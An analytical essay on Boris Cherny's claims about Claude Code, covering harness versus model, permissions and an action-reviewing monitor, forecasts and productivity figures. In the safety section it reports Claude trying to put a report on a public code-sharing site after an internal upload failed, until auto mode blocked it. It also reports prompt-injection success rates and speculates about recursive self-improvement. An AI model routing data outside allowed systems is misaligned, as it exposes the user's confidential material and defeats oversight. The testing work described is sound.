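METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Opus 4.5 on the same tasks in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Claude Code adds long instructions, to-do lists and helper agents. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each came out ahead, and Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the estimate.

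This supports Cherny's view that the model matters most. It also complicates his account of better models making scaffolding unnecessary, because METR had earlier tried Claude Code with 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 and seen no major improvement either. If the scaffolding did little for the older models on these tasks, the newer ones had little to make unnecessary.

The result doesn't rule out a gain of 10–20%, which would be easy to miss in a test like this. METR's agents also worked alone, whereas Claude Code's designers had in mind a user who checks in and changes course. ReAct is itself a harness, with the loop and tool access that produced the first big jump in Cherny's own story, so METR measured only what features beyond those add.

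Scaffolding sometimes hurt performance. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

A much larger demonstration of the harm a harness can do came in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes:

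- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code told the model to reason less by default, to shorten long waits.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had sat idle for over an hour, so Claude forgot why it was doing things.
- From April 16 to April 20, a new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final answer. On one evaluation, this line cost 3%.

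Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems. The harness was at fault, as Willison (2026) noted at the time, but the model seemed less intelligent to users. They could presumably make the opposite mistake and credit a new model for an improvement in the product.

The prompt line also shows that "no measurable loss" can be a weak guarantee. The team tested the line for several weeks and found nothing wrong, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the drop. Anthropic then promised to run a broad set for every prompt change, so its July claim about the 80% cut should rest on better tests than the April one did.

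Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had used coding agents heavily for months, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* that the jump in Claude Code seemed to come at least weeks after Opus 4.5's release. He wouldn't have been surprised if a small, unnoticed product change was behind the excitement over the model, but that is a guess, and he doesn't identify the change. He may also have needed a few weeks to start giving the model harder work. Still, the delay is a reason to doubt that the model alone caused the jump.

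Dan Shipper, who tests Claude models before release, told Cherny and Wu that he could easily tell whether a new model was better in Claude Code but could hardly tell in the ordinary Claude app. He concluded that the harness matters a lot. Cherny attributed the difference to the difficulty of the task, because all models look equal on easy tasks. Both could be right, since people can only give a model a hard programming task if a harness lets it read files and run code.

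Developers also run Claude Code with rival companies' models, which suggests that they value the harness itself. But they may just like the interface, or want a cheaper model in a tool they already know.

Release dates don't show whether the model or the harness caused an improvement, because Anthropic develops the two together. Its researchers use Claude Code daily, and Wu told Latent Space that the failures they run into help them decide what to improve in training. The team also adjusts the harness to the model, and began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model came out. When Claude Code improves with a release, users are getting a new model in a harness already fitted to it.

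### What better models don't remove

Cherny said in July that, apart from a large amount of user interface code, almost all the code left in the harness deals with safety, permissions and static analysis (working out what a command would do without running it). A more capable model still needs permissions because it can't work out through intelligence alone what a particular user or company allows, such as whether an agent may publish code.

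More capable models can even make the checks more important, because they find more ways around an obstacle. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped the second upload. In this mode, a second model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

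With better models, the harness can have a model check commands instead of asking the user to approve each one. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and, partway through, showed each of them a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Still, people who have clicked "approve" fifty times are bad at spotting dangerous requests.

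The main model now provides some of the protection itself. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will obey them. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried this on the latest Claude models without auto mode, and about 1 attempt in 1,100 succeeded. With auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models tested. The remaining risk per attempt is small, but an agent may read thousands of pages, and one successful attack can leak a company's passwords.

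The team is still adding to this part of the harness. In November it made Claude Code ask before sending the user's email address over the network. It also fixed the rules for copying and moving files, which had treated the copy command differently when Claude used its full path, "/bin/cp".

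## What Cherny infers about the pace of progress

Cherny's advice to wait for the next model depends on a broader view of how fast models improve. It has four parts:

- Models get better exponentially, at a fairly steady rate.
- A task that defeats today's model will therefore often work in about six months.
- Companies should build their products for that later model.
- People's sense of what models can do, experts included, goes out of date within months.

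Cherny explained the exponential in a February 2026 interview on Lenny's Podcast, a show about building products. Versolexis' *Head of Claude Code* transcribes the interview. Three of Anthropic's founders were the first three authors listed on the scaling laws paper, which described how language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Cherny says that thinking in exponentials is deeply ingrained at the company.

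Even if Cherny is right that progress is exponential, six months is only enough for tasks slightly beyond the current model. At METR's January estimate of a 131-day doubling time, the length of task a model can manage grows 2.6-fold in six months, so a model that manages two-hour tasks would get to about five hours. It would be about 14 months before a model could manage tasks ten times longer than the current limit.

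### Building for the next model, or for this one

Claude Code is Cherny's main example of building ahead. He told Latent Space in May 2025 that a team wanting broad appeal right away would have built something like Cursor or Windsurf, which are code editors with AI built in. His team wanted a product that might be big a year later, once the model had improved. The approach worked, but it took longer than six months. Claude Code wasn't an immediate hit, and Cherny says people took many months to understand it. He needed nine months from the public launch to hand over all his own coding.

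Anthropic was also unusually well placed to make it. In the same interview, Wu said the team planned for what models would be good at in three months, a number she called arbitrary. She also listed the directions Anthropic wanted its models to go in, such as finding the right information and finishing every part of a task. A company that trains the model can help make such a forecast come true. Outsiders have to guess, though some still plan ahead. In Anthropic's *Office Hours with Boris Cherny*, the technology chief of the finance company Ramp says his team builds for three to six months ahead because a product designed for today's model may be late by the time it ships. A startup with five months of cash can't build that far ahead unless its product is already useful to someone.

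Product overhang calls for a change to the product, because the model already has the ability. In *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum* (2026), Ko, an audience member, describes an example Cherny gave in a September talk, in which a model can write a whole function or file but the interface mostly completes the next line. If the product gives the model access to the files and a way to run the code, users can do much more on the same day. Waiting for a better model wouldn't help, because the same interface would limit it too.

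So when a product fails, it matters whether the model lacked information or misused it. Suppose a customer service agent keeps refunding the wrong amount. If it can't see the order history, the team should give it access now. If it has all the information it needs and still misreads the refund policy, a better model may help. The team can find out which by pasting the order history into the prompt and trying again.

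Cherny told Platformer in May 2026 that he still feels the same overhang he felt in 2024. If he is right, products still limit what users get from models, even after the improvement he describes.

### The memory leak

In late 2025 Claude Code had a memory leak. It didn't release memory it no longer needed, so its memory use grew until it crashed. Cherny looked for the cause in the usual way, taking a snapshot of everything the program held in memory and searching it for objects that should have been gone. A newer colleague just asked Claude to find the leak. Claude took the same kind of snapshot, wrote a small tool to analyse it, found the cause and submitted a fix before Cherny had finished.

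He told this story in December 2025 in reply to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a LessWrong post from that week, reproduces the exchange. Karpathy had written that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly put together the tools of the past year. In a podcast interview published only two months earlier, Karpathy had called autocomplete his "sweet spot". Cherny replied that he felt the same way most weeks, and that readjusting every month or two takes "significant mental work". He added that new graduates sometimes use the model best because they don't remember what older ones couldn't do.

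The story is good evidence that expectations lag behind what the model can do, since Cherny created the tool and didn't think to use it. It is weaker evidence of how good the model was, because a leak is a well-defined problem with an obvious test of success, and Cherny doesn't say how often his colleagues ask Claude first without success.

People can also overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early 2025 trial, as *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* recounts, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. METR's follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speedup, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The gap between what developers believed and what the first trial measured is still a reason to be careful with anyone's impressions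 of their own speed, including Cherny's.

### Four forecasts

| Forecast | For Cherny | At Anthropic | For developers at large |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: by the end of the year, you might not need a code editor | True by December | Partly true | Not by then, though true for some in 2026 |
| October 2025: the next model will run for days | True by December, with stop hooks | True for at least one project | No, such runs stayed rare |
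| Early 2025: the terminal will last three months | False | False | False |
| February 2026: the title "software engineer" will start to go away this year | Roles on his team have blended | Still hiring engineers | No clear sign by early December |

**The code editor.** Cherny made this forecast at Anthropic's first developer conference, and remembers the room gasping. He says he just "trace[d] the line" of Claude's growing share of code. On Lenny's Podcast, he said Claude wrote about 20% of his own code in February 2025 and 30% in May. That share hadn't risen steeply that spring, which removes one explanation for the 80–90% he gave for the whole codebase. If it keeps growing by half every three months, it reaches 100% in February 2026. But he told the Lightcone that the February share was about 10%, and tripling every three months gets there by early September 2025. His forecast falls between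 the two, so the trend could have supported quite different dates. Exponential growth also can't last long here, because a share can't exceed 100%.

The forecast still came true for Cherny. December was his first month as an engineer without opening an IDE, a code editor with other programming tools built in. At Anthropic, people were still writing 10–30% of the code in January, and presumably many of them used an editor. Karpathy wrote that month that the "no need for IDE anymore" hype was too much for now, and that he would watch the models closely on any code he cared about (quoted by bigwheels, 2026, on the forum Hacker News). Spotify's chief architect later told Cherny that he had stopped using an IDE, and Anthropic's *Q&A* with the architect gives AI's share of Spotify's pull requests as 73%.

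The next model was Opus 4.5, and in December Cherny reported runs that lasted for days with the help of stop hooks. He also told the Lightcone that a swarm of agents had built Claude Code's plugins feature over a weekend. An engineer gave Claude a specification and a task board, Claude filled the board with tickets, and other agents picked them up for a few days without human help. Most users' runs were far shorter, and in early January only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

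In Versolexis' Lightcone transcript, Cherny says that a year earlier he would have predicted the terminal would last three more months. He adds that he has been wrong so far and is "probably not the person to forecast that". His belief in fast progress helps explain why he expected something better to replace the terminal soon, and also why his team kept it, since no other interface seemed likely to stay relevant for six months. Non-programmers even learned to use a terminal just to get Claude Code.

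*'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cherny's forecast that the job title "software engineer" would "start" to go away and be replaced by "builder". By May, Cherny's manager, who hadn't coded in 15 years, was coding again, and so were the team's product manager and designer. Yet Cherny also said the team was hiring engineers as fast as it could, and predicted that in three years 100 times as many people would be writing code or using agents to write it. The title has lasted even at Ramp, where one might expect it to go first because the company runs agents throughout its engineering work. One of the two people from Ramp who spoke to Cherny is a "Staff Software Engineer". Since Cherny forecast only that the title would "start" to go away, a few companies renaming their jobs would be enough to make him right.

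His most accurate predictions were about what the next model would do, where he has an advantage. Anthropic's staff use models before release, and Opus 4.5 came out weeks after the October forecast, so he may have been describing something he had already seen. He had no such advantage in predicting what people would do with their terminals or job titles. He also has a reason to promise rapid progress, since his job includes promoting a product that benefits from it. But others noticed the change too. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes someone who wrote their last lines of code in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming.

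### "Coding is solved"

On Lenny's Podcast, Cherny said that coding was largely solved "at least for the kind of programming that I do". This is his best-known statement, and people usually quote it without the qualification. He was partly to blame for that, because moments later he called coding "pretty much solved" without qualifying it. He also expected coding to become increasingly solved for every kind of codebase over the following few months.

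In May he told Platformer that critics of the short version were "totally right". He said coding is solved for his own small, fairly new codebases, but not yet for the big ones at customers such as NASA, where the model still makes mistakes. Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. Typing code used to take perhaps half of his day, and the rest went on things like planning, debugging and talking to users. In June, according to Lichtenberg, he named NASA among the customers moving towards having Claude write all their code. This is compatible with his May comments, since a model can write every line and still need a lot of correcting.

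A commenter on the LessWrong post describes what this looked like with Opus 4.5 in a mid-sized codebase. The task was to let users resume a session after losing their connection to a server. Claude kept planning to update the user's copy of the data immediately on reconnection, which would miss the result of any job still running. The programmer suggested queuing the update behind the running job. Claude wrote this into the plan correctly, then left it out of the code. When tests caught the error, it made the server send an update after every job, which the plan didn't call for. It fixed the mistake only after the programmer told it to reread the plan.

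*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company, provides better evidence for his distinction. After adopting AI, developers there submitted 44% more pull requests to repositories created since 2022. The increase for older repositories was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories also use more modern languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

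An old or large codebase can still be overhauled if the right person is in charge. In six days, Jarred Sumner used Opus 4.8 to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in a different language. Cherny thinks a team of engineers would have needed about a year. But Sumner created Bun, and Lichtenberg points out that nobody else could have supervised the job as well.

Cherny has much the same advantage with Claude Code. Ashley (2026), in *100% AI-Generated Code*, considers Cherny's workflow an upper bound on what is possible, because Cherny is an expert user, has direct access to the people who develop the model, and designed his workflow around it. Ashley contrasts this with the *Science* study of Python code on GitHub, which found a productivity gain of 3.6%, all of it among experienced developers. That figure is too low for late 2026, since the study came out in January and mostly describes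 older tools.

### What the productivity figures count

Cherny has given several figures for Anthropic's engineers. The May figure comes from his interview on the Big Technology podcast, which Huxiu's *Claude Code负责人谈爆发式增长背后的80倍需求与Agent革命* (2026) translates into Chinese.

| Date and occasion | Increase | Multiple | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, the Lightcone | 150% per engineer since Claude Code came out | 2.5 | "Productivity", not defined |
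| February 2026, Lenny's Podcast | 200% per engineer over the past year | 3 | Pull requests |
| May 2026, Big Technology | About 250% per engineer since Claude Code came out | 3.5 | Code produced |
| June 2026, Anthropic's blog post | Not per engineer | About 8 | Lines of code |

These figures don't show productivity accelerating, because the unit changes from row to row. The two figures from February also come with different accounts of how much Anthropic's engineering team had grown in a year. It had doubled according to one podcast and quadrupled according to the other.

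Fortune's *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (2026) dates the eightfold increase in the last row from the beginning of the year, whereas Lichtenberg gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The longer baseline is far more plausible, since Cherny's own figures rose only modestly between February and May. Hiring would also raise a company-wide total even if nobody worked faster.

Cherny compares these gains with his time at Meta, where hundreds of people might work for a year to raise productivity by 2%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the recent gains are measured in pull requests written by Claude, and Meta's were not.

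Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how much the unit matters. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, the combined effects were:

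- Lines of code: 17.3 times as many
- Commits: 2.8 times (an increase of 180%)
- Pull requests: 2.5 times
- Projects worked on: 1.5 times
- Releases: 1.3 times

A company could truthfully report any of these as its gain from AI. Cherny's multiples of 2.5 to 3.5 fit the middle of the list but are little evidence about the bottom of it. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use of them.

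Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights , output is:

*Y* = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code and *h* the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more or AI takes over some of their work.

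Cherny describes the same problem at Anthropic. Once Claude wrote the code, review became the bottleneck, then maintenance and security. His answer is to automate each in turn. Demirer expects something similar, and in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* he advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time.

He and colleagues followed one company through that process. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and developers got AI tools with no spending limit. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

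That figure is the one to compare with Cherny's threefold increase, because both are simple before-and-after comparisons. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave roughly 1.14-fold and 1.18-fold increases, neither clearly different from no effect, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

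The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests weren't just the same work split into smaller pieces. The share that developers later reversed stayed flat, which fits Cherny's statement that quality at Anthropic has held steady. But developers only reverse changes when somebody notices a problem, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. More of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment.

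The two studies differ on whether new models caused the gains. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches, as Cherny would expect. In the other study, He and colleagues couldn't separate the models' effect from that of everything else that was changing. When they tested a made-up release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They did find that gains grew as developers used AI more, which is in tension with Cherny's remark that newcomers often use it best.

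### Models that improve themselves

Cherny said on the Lightcone podcast that the disappearance of "software engineer" as a job title was the "lower bound" of what to expect if the trend merely continued.

He said the upper bound was "a lot scarier". In that scenario, a model would reach ASL-4 by recursively improving itself, with each version helping to build a better one. He also mentioned catastrophic misuse, such as designing viruses.

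Cherny was speaking loosely about ASL-4, one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Each level is a set of safeguards, and a model's ability to speed up AI research is one of several things that can require a higher level. He was right that Anthropic's policy at the time tied stricter safeguards to that ability.

By May he was treating the upper bound as likely. He agreed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who sees a 60% chance that models will start to improve themselves by 2028. In June he said Claude Code might be "the first product that actually just takes off", because it writes all its own code, reviews its own security and has begun to suggest its own features. On many mornings he finds pull requests that Claude initiated, tested and illustrated with screenshots overnight.

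But Claude Code is the harness, and rewriting it doesn't change the model it runs. METR found that Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code, so a harness that only improves itself would probably soon stop producing gains. For the improvements to compound, Claude has to help train better models. Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code every day, so it may already be speeding up that work, but pull requests to Claude Code don't measure by how much. When asked in June whether the speed of all this worried him, Cherny said yes and called it one of the big risks of AI.
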